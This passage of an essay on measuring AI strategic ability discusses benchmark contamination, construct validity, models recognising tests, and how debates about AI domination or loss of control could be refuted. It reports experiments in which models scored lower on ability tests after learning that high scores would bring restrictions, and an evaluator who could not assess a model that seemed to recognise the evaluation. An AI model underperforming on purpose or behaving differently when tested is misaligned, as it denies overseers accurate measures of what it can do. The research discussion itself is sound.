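A model may also do poorly by choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can gain by betraying one another, it is unclear whether a model that fails to cooperate doesn't understand the benefit or has decided against it. Contests with a clear winner avoid some of this ambiguity. But Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

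### What can make AI look stronger than it is

A model that has already seen the test questions may remember the answers. Freshly generated games prevent this, but they don't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of games from the same generator. The model's score would then reflect direct practice, which outsiders might mistake for transfer from coding. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule this out, which is another reason to prefer experiments in which researchers control the training.

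Even a score earned without cheating may not predict performance outside the test. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle large ones. Similarly, success against simulated suppliers may not carry over to real ones.

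Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks tested models on complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small lead on a typical benchmark is therefore weak evidence for either view.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this could bias the results in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple detector trained on this activity could identify the test more than 70% of the time for every model. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but that difference may not affect their behavior.

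Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. The small experiment with Fable 5.2 suggested a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Researchers testing strategic skill could vary how realistic the same contest looks and check whether the results change.

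### Changing the definition afterwards

If AI wins most of the generated card games, a supporter of the difference view could reply that card games were never real strategy. If AI loses, a supporter of the continuity view could blame the harness. Either reply might be right, but it would carry little weight if its author thought of it only after seeing the result.

*Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, borrows a framework from social science that separates a broad idea, the specific definition adopted for it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. For example, "strategy" is a broad idea, "keeping an advantage for a month over opponents who adapt" is one specific definition of it, and a negotiation game could be the instrument. If both sides agree on the definition and the instrument beforehand, a side that dislikes the result can still criticise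 the test, but it has to say which of its earlier decisions was a mistake.

Such agreement is hard to reach. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Standards of evidence can matter just as much. Uuk and colleagues checked how their ratings of the same studies would change with a stricter or more generous rater, and the verdict on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The two sides should therefore also agree on the scoring rules.

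### Can either view be refuted in time?

Each view has a version that makes no predictions. In the continuity version, some future AI will have whatever domination requires, but supporters give no date or rate of progress and don't limit which new methods count as growth of the old ones. They can explain any failure by saying that AI isn't capable enough yet. In the difference version, real strategic intelligence is defined as whatever AI hasn't managed so far, so supporters can explain any success by saying that the task didn't require it.

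Better versions of the two views include a specific prediction. For example, a supporter of the continuity view might predict that by the end of 2028 a general model with no special training in contests will beat experienced amateurs at an unfamiliar negotiation game that lasts several weeks, while a supporter of the difference view might predict that it won't.

Uuk and colleagues argue that weak findings in current systems don't disconfirm the theoretical case for loss of control, because the relevant behaviour may emerge only in more capable systems. That is correct, but supporters of the continuity view can't use this argument indefinitely, because they expect weaker forms of the necessary abilities to appear first. If strategic competence appeared suddenly, that would fit the difference view better.

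Evidence against the continuity view would take years to collect, because a short stall in strategic skill would be weak evidence. Suppose strategic skill is expected to keep pace with the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which doubles about every four months. After two years without progress, it would be six doublings behind, or a factor of 64. A poor harness might explain one missing doubling, but probably not six. Such a stall would count against the training claim. It would not count against the sufficiency claim, that present abilities would be enough at a high enough level, because only systems far more capable than today's could test that.

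Evidence against the difference view could come sooner if its supporters name the missing ability and that ability comes in degrees. If they say that AI can't learn an opponent's habits over several months, a model that did so against amateurs would prove them wrong long before any model could threaten a government. If the ability appeared abruptly, or if only a real struggle with a government could reveal it, the evidence might come too late for anyone to prepare.
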